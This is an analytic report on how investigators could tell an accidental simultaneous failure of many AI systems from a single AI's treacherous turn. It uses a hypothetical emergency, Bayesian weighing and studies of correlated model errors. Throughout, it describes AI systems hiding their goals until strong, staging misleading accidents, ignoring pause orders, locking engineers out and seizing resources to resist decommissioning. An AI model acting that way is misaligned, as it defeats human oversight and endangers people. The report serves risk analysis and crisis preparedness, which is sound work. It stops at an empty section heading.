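# How to tell a simultaneous failure of many AI systems from a single AI's treacherous turn

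## The two scenarios and why they can look alike

A sudden AI catastrophe could begin in at least two ways. In a *simultaneous failure*, many AI systems belonging to different organisations fail dangerously within hours or days, without anyone directing them. In a *treacherous turn*, a single AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts against human interests once it expects to succeed. Neither has happened. Researchers have mostly discussed the two separately, but people in the first hours of a real event would have to treat them as competing explanations of the same facts.

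### Models, instances, vendors and goals

Training produces a *model*, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns inputs into outputs. Each running copy of a model is an *instance*, and thousands of instances can run at once from the same weights. A *vendor* is a company that develops and supplies models. A bank, a haulage firm and a grid operator may all buy from one vendor or from three, so ten thousand misbehaving instances could be copies of one model or of a dozen models with nothing obvious in common. Most of the systems that matter here are *agents*, which are models that a company has connected to software tools and allowed to act, for instance by sending payments, without a person approving each step.

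A model is *misaligned* when it pursues goals other than the ones its developers or users intended. This is different from being mistaken about the facts. A delivery agent with an outdated map may send a lorry into a river while pursuing the goal its owner gave it.

Misalignment can arise because developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it scores better on some measure. The model ends up with whatever goals this process produces. In *outer* misalignment, the measure itself is bad. For example, a policing system scored on reducing *reported* crime can do well by discouraging reports. In *inner* misalignment, the model picks up an unrelated goal, such as avoiding shutdown, that happened to go along with high scores during training.

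Having more money, computers or authority makes many goals, good and bad, easier to reach. An AI *seeks influence* when it acts to expand its control over such things. The phrase comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and covers much more than persuasion. He counts control of the military as a central example.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The key passage, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, begins with decades of progress in AI. Driverless lorries occasionally crash and military drones kill civilians, but investigators trace the accidents to the machines' poor judgement, and smarter machines have fewer accidents. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. A research group then builds a far more general AI and tests it in a sandbox,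 a closed environment where it can do no damage. The AI behaves very well, and even better as its intelligence grows, so the researchers let it out.

The lesson that smarter machines are safer was true of every system people had drawn it from, but it fails for an AI clever enough to understand its own position. Once such an AI is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation", in Bostrom's words.

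Before a treacherous turn, an AI with unfriendly goals would behave well because humans could still switch it off or retrain it if it showed those goals, and it would then lose its chance of achieving them. Good behaviour is therefore the sensible policy for both friendly and unfriendly systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, likewise says that revealing the conflict early would trigger modification or shutdown.

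If both kinds of AI pass the test, passing it is weak evidence of which kind we have. The legal scholar John Danaher raises this problem in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which looks pointless may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so they don't count it as evidence against God. Danaher argues that Bostrom blocks the inference from "seems safe" to "is safe" in much the same way. He asks whether any amount of testing could satisfy someone who reasons like this, and finds no clear answer in Bostrom's book. The objection applies most strongly to tests of outward behaviour that the AI can recognise as tests. It applies less to evidence the AI does not control, though how much of that exists is a practical question.

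Two of Bostrom's variants make the diagnosis harder. In one, the AI accepts being shut down because it expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It malfunctions in some interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who carry out the post-mortem draw a false lesson and trust the next system more. An apparent accident could be part of a plan. In the other, an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor does so by being helpful, until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it already has the power to implant them, it may act at once, and investigators who search its past for months of scheming will find none. These variants stretch the idea quite far, and the main case is still an AI with a plan. In this report, *planner* means the single AI whose plan explains the events, however many copies or hijacked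 systems carry it out.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano says that an AI catastrophe probably won't come from one malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, at least if AI progress is slow enough for companies to deploy AI systems across the economy first. The second half describes a sudden breakdown, which he calls a correlated automation failure, in such a world. It is the best-known version of a simultaneous failure, though it includes an element that a simultaneous failure doesn't require.

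That ingredient is influence-seeking. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well, because doing the job is a good way to be given more responsibility. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because a great many goals lead to influence-seeking and few match what the developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

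Suppose some of these systems do get through. At first they make themselves useful and look harmless. Now and then one fails badly: an automated company disappears with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources when its owners try to decommission it. People understand the problem in general terms but don't know how large it is, and fixing it is expensive. They may be waiting for a *warning shot*, a smaller accident that reveals the danger before a catastrophe. Christiano argues that if engineers are good at catching small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one to alarm anybody.

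Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if much of it failed together. The breakdown then runs roughly as follows:

1. A local shock arrives, probably when the world is already under strain from a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.
2. A few automated systems respond badly to it.
3. Their failures turn the local shock into a larger disturbance.
4. The disturbance pushes more systems outside the conditions they met in training, where nobody has good reason to expect them to work, and they fail too.
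5. Frightened people make things worse as the institutions and incentives they normally rely on stop working.

The third and fourth steps reinforce each other. Each system changes the conditions that the others must respond to, so they can affect each other without exchanging instructions. For example, a trading system that suddenly sells heavily moves the price, which the next trading system uses as input.

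Christiano's account includes two processes that he does not separate sharply. Some systems fail because they are brittle, while others stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. The second process overlaps with what later sections call joint defection, where several misaligned AIs turn at the same moment. Brittle systems alone can cause a simultaneous failure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humans can lose control through disruption without any AI gaining it.

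In the comments under the essay, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. Every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, he argued, and the world might not recover, but that does not make it likely. Another commenter replied that something similar did happen in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo's argument seems to be a good reason to doubt that systems would choose to stop cooperating, but it does not apply to the brittle ones, which fail whatever their interests are.

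A later commenter returned to the essay for examples of what these systems would do and found it "all very vague". The complaint is fair, because the cascade is compatible with systems that freeze, act erratically or grab resources. That vagueness may be tolerable in a forecast, but it is a serious weakness for someone trying to identify the cascade while it is under way, because a description that fits nearly any behaviour is hard to rule out.

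Christiano wrote that the immediate consequences of a correlated automation failure "may not be easily distinguished from other kinds of breakdown" of complex and brittle systems, or from conflict among people. He thought the key difference was that people can clear up after an ordinary accident, but after this kind of failure they would still face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

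This works well as a definition, but it does not help much in the first hours because it depends on facts that only become available after the emergency. It separates Christiano's catastrophe from an ordinary accident but not from a treacherous turn, which would also leave a powerful misaligned AI in place.

### Speed, number and the kind of misalignment

Three variables are enough to distinguish the best-known accounts of AI takeover: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly beforehand, whether one AI or many take over, and what kind of misalignment is involved.

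| Variable | Treacherous turn, classic version | Correlated automation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A sudden jump in capability | Gradual growth over years |
| One AI or many | One | Many |
| Misalignment | Outer or inner | Inner |

On paper the two scenarios are far apart. In an emergency most of that distance disappears.

Speed here means the speed of AI progress before the catastrophe. Either catastrophe could unfold in an afternoon. Slow progress doesn't rule out a lone planner. In a world already full of capable AI systems, one of them could still buy more hardware, improve itself faster than its competitors and pull ahead until nothing could stop it. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano gave a reason to think this is harder than it sounds. He argued that where AI is very widely deployed, one system behaving badly is not generally a problem,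 because the others would oppose it or flag it for humans. If so, a lone planner is less likely to succeed in such a world, though this is weaker evidence about whether one might try.

The kind of misalignment is also hard to use to tell the two scenarios apart. A superintelligent AI would probably behave much the same while seizing control whether its training goal was badly chosen or it acquired a goal by accident. A simultaneous failure of brittle systems may involve no misaligned goals, only a fault that many systems share.

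The remaining difference is the number of AIs, but in the first hour people can count only misbehaving systems. A single AI acting through thousands of copies of itself, or through other vendors' systems that it has hijacked, would also produce a high count.

The two scenarios differ in whether anything is aiming at the result. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists "intent", meaning whether some actor deliberately aims at the outcome, among six axes for sorting AI crises. It applies that axis to AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and concentrations of power, but for loss of control it uses three others: how concentrated the capability is, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun improving itself. An AI carrying out a plan and a cascade of accidents could therefore fall into the same category. The definition of loss of control in the *International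 AI Safety Report 2026*, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts for emergency response, is just as broad. It covers "one or more" AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such breadth is sensible for deciding that there is an emergency, but someone still has to find the cause.

### One hour, two stories

The following example is hypothetical. At 9:00 on a weekday morning, payment agents at three banks, built on models from two vendors, start refusing transfers to fuel suppliers. By 9:15, the logistics agents of two large haulage firms, which use a third vendor's model, have sent hundreds of lorries away from their scheduled depots. At 9:30, power-dispatch agents, which schedule power stations and set their output, cut supply to parts of two cities. Staff tell the agents to pause. Some do, while others carry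 on and log the instruction as suspected fraud. At 9:50, engineers at one of the vendors find they cannot log in to their own control console.

In the first story, a data supplier sent out a corrupted list of sanctioned companies overnight, and the list included the fuel suppliers. The payment agents stopped paying them, as they were designed to. When the logistics agents found depots without fuel, they sent the lorries elsewhere. The dispatch agents forecast demand partly from freight and payment data, and that morning's data was unlike anything in their training. A fraud alert was already active, so an unusual order to stop everything looked like fraud. The console was in one of the cities that lost power.

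In the second story, one vendor's model has been waiting for a chance to lock people out of the console. It runs at one of the banks and has gained control of agents from the other vendors. It stops fuel and freight to slow any human response, ignores the orders to pause, and cuts the power where people might have been able to shut it down.

Every observation in the invented hour fits both scenarios. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that how a failure starts and how it spreads each need their own explanation. The invented hour shows why, because the staff can see almost nothing but the spread, while the two scenarios differ mainly in how the failure started.

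Acting on the wrong explanation would cause serious harm. If responders mistake the accident for a planner, they may disconnect every AI agent in payments, freight and power, including the healthy ones that are still getting food and medicine to people. They may also cut off the vendors whose engineers need to compare findings to find the bad list. If they mistake a planner for an accident, they will follow good practice for an outage by restoring service, restarting the agents and perhaps asking the vendors' models to help trace the fault. That would give the planner its access back and several more hours to use it.

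There is some evidence that experienced officials would feel this bind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin had struck vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They judged that the government could hardly do both.

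Four two-hour games cannot show what a government would do. The players were also mainly choosing among culprits, and the scenario did not develop the alternative of an accident involving many vendors' systems. Adding that alternative would make their problem harder, because they would also have to consider that there might be no culprit. The scenario also made delay dangerous. When the players reconvened, one week later in the game, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

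## Listing the possible explanations and what each predicts

At least three explanations besides the accident and the planner fit the invented hour. Investigators who consider only those two could end up choosing between two wrong answers.

### Five explanations

A *shared trigger* is an input, date, update or event that reaches many systems and sets off the same fault in each. The corrupted sanctions list was the shared trigger for the payment agents at three banks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several components fail together because of one thing they all depended on. This explanation also covers the diverted lorries and the power cuts, as knock-on effects.

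The *planner* explanation is the second story from the invented hour, a single AI's treacherous turn.

*Contagion* is the spread of bad behaviour from one AI system to another through messages, shared files or imitation. Suppose an agent at one bank wrongly marks the fuel suppliers as fraudsters in a database that other banks' agents consult. Those agents block the suppliers too and add their own entries, which make the accusation look better supported. Nobody planned this, and most of the agents are at fault only in trusting each other.

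In a *joint defection*, several misaligned AIs turn at the same time because each judges that it has a good opportunity. They might have exchanged messages beforehand, but they might not need to. If models from three vendors have each been waiting for a day when the control rooms are overstretched, all three could choose the same day independently.

The remaining possibility is an ordinary *outside cause*. A cloud provider's outage could cut off the data feeds and the vendor's console at the same time. A human attacker could also be using AI to break into banks and power companies. The AI might do nearly all the work, but a human would have chosen the goal. Outages and attacks leave different traces, so investigators should treat them as separate explanations as soon as they have relevant evidence.

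A real event could combine these explanations. A planner might wait for an outage, or start a contagion on purpose. The arithmetic below only works if each event is counted under one heading. A sensible rule is to count any combination that includes a planner under *planner*, because the planner would still be there after engineers had repaired everything else.

### Weighing the evidence

Intelligence analysts regularly face this kind of problem, and Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) gives them a procedure for it. Heuer thought analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely, find that the facts fit it, and stop. But most of those facts usually fit the other explanations too.

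The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells analysts to bring together people with different backgrounds and list every explanation they can think of. The analysts then draw a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. They work along each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation, and delete the rows that don't help tell the explanations apart. The leading explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Before reporting, the analysts check how much their conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong, and name future observations that would change their minds.

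Heuer compares evidence that fits many explanations to a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. Much of the evidence in the invented hour is like this. Blackouts, refused payments and ignored instructions to pause would be signs that something terrible was happening, but we would expect them under all five explanations, so they can't help us choose one.

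Probability theory makes this exact. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. It converts the odds before the evidence arrived (the prior odds) into the odds afterwards (the posterior odds):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose investigators initially think a shared trigger is nine times as likely as a planner, so the prior odds of a planner are 1 to 9. They then discover that agents at a bank and a haulage firm, running on different vendors' models, rented servers from the same small hosting company the night before. They judge that they would have a 30% chance of finding something like this if there were a planner, and a 1% chance if there were only a shared trigger. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the odds of a planner become 30 to 9. If these are the only two possible explanations, the probability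 of a planner has risen from 10% to about 77%.

Suppose the power then goes out in a third city. If the investigators think this had a 20% chance of happening under each explanation, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 30 to 9. The odds would also stay there if the chance had been 0.1% under each, because even a very rare event is not evidence for either explanation when it is equally likely under both.

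Investigators can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Five hundred copies of a model that receive the same input will tend to make the same odd transfer, so the 500 transfers count as roughly one observation. An analyst who treated them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, would get a combined ratio of more than 10²⁰.

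The formula also helps with Danaher's worry that no amount of testing could satisfy someone who suspects a hidden planner. Heuer distinguishes a disproved explanation, which some evidence contradicts, from an unproven one, for which nobody has found evidence yet. Deception often stays unproven for a long time because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American intelligence reported no sign that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see preparations that India was trying to hide.

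Finding no traces of a planner is strong evidence against one only if the search would probably have found them. Suppose a search never reports traces when there is no planner, but misses a real planner's traces 80% of the time. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of a planner by 0.8, which is a small change. If the search would miss the traces only 5% of the time, finding nothing divides the odds by 20.

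Heuer's method gives the prior odds no clear place, and that weakness matters here. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) asked 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, from 5% to 45%, and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Half of them had received half a day's training in Heuer's method.

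The training seemed to make analysts more likely to consider which evidence could separate the tribes. Of the 25 trained analysts, 20 did so, compared with 8 of the 25 untrained ones. But only 3 of the trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. The two groups were about equally bad at naming the most likely tribe, which 9 of 25 trained analysts and 8 of 24 untrained analysts got right.

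This was a paper exercise after a short course, so it is weak evidence about experienced teams. Still, analysts can easily fix the problem by keeping the grid, writing the prior odds in its top row, and filling the cells with probabilities instead of pluses and minuses. Heuer himself offered probabilities as an option.

### The predictions side by side

The table below applies the grid to the five explanations. Its entries describe typical cases and follow mostly from the definitions above, because nobody has a set of real AI catastrophes to check them against.

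| Sign | Shared trigger | Planner | Contagion | Joint defection | Outside cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across vendors | Follows whoever received the trigger, then whoever depends on them | Starts with one model; reaches others where it gained access | Moves along connections between systems, one after another | Follows similar goals, even between unconnected systems | Follows the failed service or the attacker's targets |
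| Link to a trigger | Close; the same input produces the same fault again | Loose; timing follows opportunity | Each new case follows contact with an affected system | A widely visible event that makes success look likelier | An outage or break-in comes before the AI faults |
| Concentration of resources | None, or gains scattered at random | Money, computers or access collect under one AI's control | Scattered, unless grabbing resources is the behaviour that spreads | Several separate pools, possibly rivals | None in an outage; people benefit from an attack |
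| Concealment | Little; errors happen in plain view | Likely, before onset as well as during it | Little, unless hiding is the behaviour that spreads | Likely in each system separately, before onset | None in an outage; human attackers hide their tracks |
| Division of labour | The same mistake many times over | Different actions that help one another | Later systems imitate earlier ones | Duplicated or clashing efforts, unless the AIs communicate | None in an outage; likely in an organised attack |
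| Reaction to countermeasures | The same fault continues, or stops | A block in one place changes behaviour elsewhere | Spread stops where responders cut connections | Each system adapts for itself; some may back down | None in an outage; attackers change tactics |
| After shutdown | Fault returns if the trigger is still there | Any surviving copies carry on; restarted ones may behave well and wait | Clean systems stay healthy until reconnected | Stopping one vendor's systems leaves the others active | Systems recover with the service; attackers return if they still have access |

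Investigators might find two of these signs, concentration of resources and concealment, before anything goes wrong. Most of the others appear only when things start to go wrong.

A high number of affected vendors fits every explanation in the table, although it is likely to get the most attention at first. It is more useful to ask which systems did not go wrong. If the unaffected agents are exactly the ones that never received the sanctions list, a shared trigger looks likely. If they received the list and ignored it, while agents without it went wrong, the list is probably not the cause.

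Division of labour is better evidence for telling a planner from an accident, although people could easily see it where it doesn't exist. Payment agents and power-dispatch agents have different jobs, so they will do different kinds of damage when they fail. For the damage to count as division of labour, one group's actions have to help another's. For example, agents at one firm might lock engineers out of a console just before those engineers could have stopped agents at another firm.

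Heuer also suggests noting how easily someone could have faked each item of evidence, which can limit how much weight the item deserves. Suppose an AI planning a treacherous turn would stage a convincing trigger for an accident, such as a corrupted list, 30% of the time. The probability of finding a trigger after a real accident is at most 100%, so finding one favours an accident by at most 10 to 3, even if the list matches the failures perfectly.

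### Would similar systems turn together?

Joint defection blurs the distinction between a simultaneous failure and a treacherous turn, because the systems together look like a simultaneous failure while each one is making a treacherous turn. A sudden shock makes the diagnosis even harder, because the event that breaks brittle systems may also show misaligned ones that humans are too busy to respond.

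If the AIs all run on the same weights, even the difference between one planner and many defectors shrinks, because ten thousand copies that each reach the same decision without communicating could act much like one AI with a plan. The remaining difference is mostly practical. Responders who defeat a planner have dealt with the source of the trouble, but after a joint defection they also have to find the misaligned systems that haven't acted yet.

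How likely this is depends partly on how alike AI systems are. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first advanced AIs would be very alike. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing one. The few that trained their own would imitate whatever had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would also use one generation of AI to help build the next, which could pass on the same goals.

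Hubinger concluded that nearly all the systems would be aligned or nearly all misaligned, to about the same degree. Misaligned systems that had learned to hide their goals could easily coordinate. He therefore expected them to defect all at once or not at all, probably without a warning shot.

Several people disagreed in the comments. One critic asked what exactly would be alike, since companies might share algorithms but *fine-tune* their models, meaning train them further for particular jobs, on very different data. The critic expected alignment to depend heavily on that data. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly directs it to a task without changing its underlying goals. The critic also noted that humans are very similar to one another yet often fail to cooperate.

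Much of the argument was about warning shots, which the critic thought similarity between AIs would not rule out unless capability also jumped. If the whole population of AIs improves gradually, people should catch some clumsy deceptions before a coordinated takeover succeeds. A misaligned system might also gamble on a bad plan because its developers were about to replace it. Hubinger thought similarity made both less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle and a system has less reason to gamble if its replacement will probably share its goals.

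Another commenter explained how there could be no failed takeover attempts even if AI progress is gradual. Taking over the world, deceiving people and judging whether a takeover would succeed are separate abilities. If AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before they are able to take over, they won't try until they are likely to succeed.

The critic agreed that this was plausible for takeover attempts but still expected smaller deceptions, since people deceive each other long before they can seize a country. Assuming gradual progress and no practical solution to the alignment problem, the critic gave a 90% chance of a warning shot comparable to an AI embezzling money from a company it runs, a 60% chance of one that caused major damage, and a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world.

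The critic and Hubinger disagreed partly about words, because the critic counted deception that researchers catch in a laboratory and Hubinger wanted real harm from a deployed system. The critic seems right about small deceptions, and the mutiny argument seems right about takeover attempts. If so, a record of AIs deceiving people for their own ends should raise the odds of both a planner and a joint defection relative to a shared trigger, but it won't help much in telling the first two apart. The lack of any failed takeover attempt should barely lower the odds of either.

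Similarity between models is hard to use as evidence, because models alike enough to defect together are probably also alike enough to share a fault. If researchers find that different vendors' models are very similar, they should take both joint defection and a shared trigger more seriously.

### Where the prior odds could come from

Expert surveys are one source of prior odds. In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to estimate the probability of various scenarios on that assumption. They published results in 2021.

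One scenario was a single hostile superintelligence, as in Bostrom's book, and another was Christiano's influence-seeking systems. Each received 16% on average. The researchers could also choose a gradual loss of influence to AIs with easily measured goals, a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse, or "other scenarios". "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, which is a good reason for investigators to reserve some probability for an explanation nobody has listed.

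Taken at face value, the two 16% figures give prior odds of 1 to 1 between a lone planner and Christiano's scenario. But the median respondent rated their confidence in their estimates at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The middle half of the answers for the single superintelligence ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Christiano's scenario also combines brittle systems with defecting ones, so it doesn't match any single column of the table.

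A bigger problem is that the respondents were assuming an existential catastrophe. An investigator at 9:50 in the invented hour knows only that payments, lorries and power are failing. In most such cases the cause will probably be an outage, a bad update or a human attack, because these happen every year and there has never been an AI takeover.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave an average probability of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks in which people use AI, and about 17% for misaligned AI. This suggests fairly similar prior odds for human attackers and misaligned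 AIs, although the categories overlap. Another category, "multi-agent risks", includes both cascading failures and collusion between AIs, which an investigator would need to distinguish.

These percentages may be much too high. The experts rated only risks in their own specialities, where they may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues point out that estimates for misalignment are hard to calibrate without historical cases. They also report that forecasting tournaments put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly.

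Consulting more experts probably wouldn't settle the matter. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider it likely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent. While 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. People who are certain that AIs will only ever be tools would assign a prior probability of zero to a planner, which no likelihood ratio could change.

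The amount published about an explanation doesn't show how likely it is either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that researchers have written extensively about power-seeking AI. That mainly reflects what they find important.

Investigators can instead try several priors and see whether the answer changes. If they start from even odds, the discovery of the rented servers, with its likelihood ratio of 30, makes a planner 30 times as likely as a shared trigger. Someone impressed by the long record of ordinary failures might start from odds of 1 to 1,000, and the same discovery would raise those odds to only 3 to 100. That person would need further evidence with a ratio of about 33 to reach even odds. Organisations that expect to investigate such an event could write down priors from both of Field's camps beforehand, then work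 out which evidence would bring the two sides to the same conclusion.

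## Before onset: measuring whether different vendors' systems would fail together

One input to those priors, how often systems from different vendors would fail together by accident, can be measured before anything goes wrong. If five vendors' agents misbehaved on the same morning, that would be strong evidence that something was coordinating them if accidental joint failures almost never happen, but weak evidence if they happen fairly easily.

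### What separate vendors share

Competing vendors build their systems with many of the same resources. They train on overlapping collections of public text and code. Some also use *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, possibly a competitor's. Vendors use many of the same software libraries, rent computers from the same few cloud companies, and check their models against the same evaluation suites, or standard sets of test tasks. Once deployed, their agents may also read the same live data, as the payment agents in the invented hour did.

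| What vendors share | How it could make their systems fail together | How to check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same gaps, false beliefs or poisoned documents reach every model | Ask vendors which sources they used; plant harmless marker texts in public sources and see which models pick them up |
| Distillation and common base models | Errors pass from one model to its imitators, and an input that misleads one often misleads its relatives | Compare the models' wrong answers |
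| Evaluation suites and safety training data | Dangers that the usual tests miss go uncorrected everywhere | Test with private scenarios that no vendor has seen |
| Software libraries and agent tools | One bad update or malicious instruction affects every system that uses the tool | List the versions in use; insert harmless test instructions |
| Cloud hosts | One outage stops several vendors' models, and perhaps their control consoles | Map where each system runs; rehearse losing a site |
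| Live data | The same false entry reaches many agents at once | Feed each system a corrupted copy in a closed environment |

The first four rows draw on Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which analyzes what happens when AI models write software, defend it and attack it. Ghanem points out that choosing a different vendor changes less than buyers might expect. The other vendor's model has a different training procedure and perhaps a different ancestry, but it was usually trained on much of the same data.

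Even systems that shared none of these things might not fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each of two systems fails on a random half of the hard ones, independently of the other, and never on the rest. Each system then fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, they would fail together on 0.01%, but they fail together on 0.5%, fifty times as often. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that programmers had written separately from one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

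### What a small common cause does to the odds

Reliability engineers often estimate joint failures with the *beta-factor model*. It divides each component's probability of failure, *p*, into two parts. A share β comes from common causes, which the model assumes break every component at once. The rest comes from causes that strike each component separately. For *n* components, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

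P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If five AI systems each have a 0.01 probability of failing dangerously on a given day, and their failures are independent, the probability that all five fail on the same day is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. That is about once in 27 million years. If 5% of each system's failures instead come from a shared cause that makes all five fail together, the probability rises to about 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, because independent failures add a negligible amount. All five would then fail together about once every five and a half years, five million times as often.

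Adding a sixth or a tenth vendor's system barely helps, because it reduces only the chance that all the systems fail independently at the same time, which was already negligible. Reducing β helps, and so does making every system more reliable.

The effect is also easy to miss if someone looks only at pairs of systems. With the same numbers, two systems fail together about six times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but the correlation between their failures is only about 0.05. Most people would probably dismiss that as a weak association.

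The value of β can change which explanation is more likely, even when investigators have the same evidence. Suppose they think the chance that a planner acts through all five systems on a given day is one in a million. If accidents are independent, a planner is 10,000 times as likely as an accident to explain five failures in a day. If β is 5%, an accident is 500 times as likely as a planner to explain them.

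The 5% is only an illustration, and the model is crude because it can't represent a partial failure, though a real common cause might break three systems out of five. The model still shows which number to look for.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence comes from test questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models answering 14,042, and 20 models rating how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched. They counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, so that two good models would not look alike merely because both are usually right. In the set of 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of such questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the set of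 349 models, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random.

Using different vendors provides only a little protection against this. Among the 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement between two models by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the accuracy of just one of the two raised it by more than 5 points. Company and ancestry mattered more in the largest set, which consists of open models. But in all three sets, more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

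As the beta-factor example suggested, measuring pairs of models is not enough to predict how often a whole group will fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of them (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. The predictions matched the observed rate for two models but fell further below it as the group grew, and for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

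Measuring systems in pairs cannot show how often three or more would fail together. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently of each other. This is consistent with all three failing together an eighth of the time, if the three are fully independent; a quarter of the time, if the number of failures on each occasion is always odd; or never, if that number is always even.

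Chen's explanation for the gap has the same form as the beta-factor model: with some probability every model fails on a problem, and otherwise the models err separately. The implied common share is much larger than 5%. The best single model got 16.4% of the mathematics problems wrong, so every other model also missed about a third of those problems.

Using that third as β in the formula would be a mistake. All the models may have missed a problem because it was hard, and an airline's booking agents and a bank's payment agents rarely face the same hard problem at the same moment. Seventeen events is also a small sample. And sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and in some cases the models agreed with each other because the test was flawed.

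Multiple-choice tests probably make joint failure look rarer than it would be in a blackout. Among 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, Chen found none that all 52 models missed. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for free answers, every model failed on 10 of them. With dozens of models and only four options, at least one model will usually guess right, but an agent deciding what to do in a blackout has no list of options to guess from.

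Systems also seem more likely to fail together under unusual conditions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then checked which tests each program failed. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%, and the average overlap was considerably stronger. Using several models helped a little. When five programs from several models voted on each answer, the vote achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with under 30% when all five came from the same model. A shock is more like an edge case than an ordinary input, so a test under ordinary conditions is likely to underestimate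 β.

### Choosing systems that fail differently

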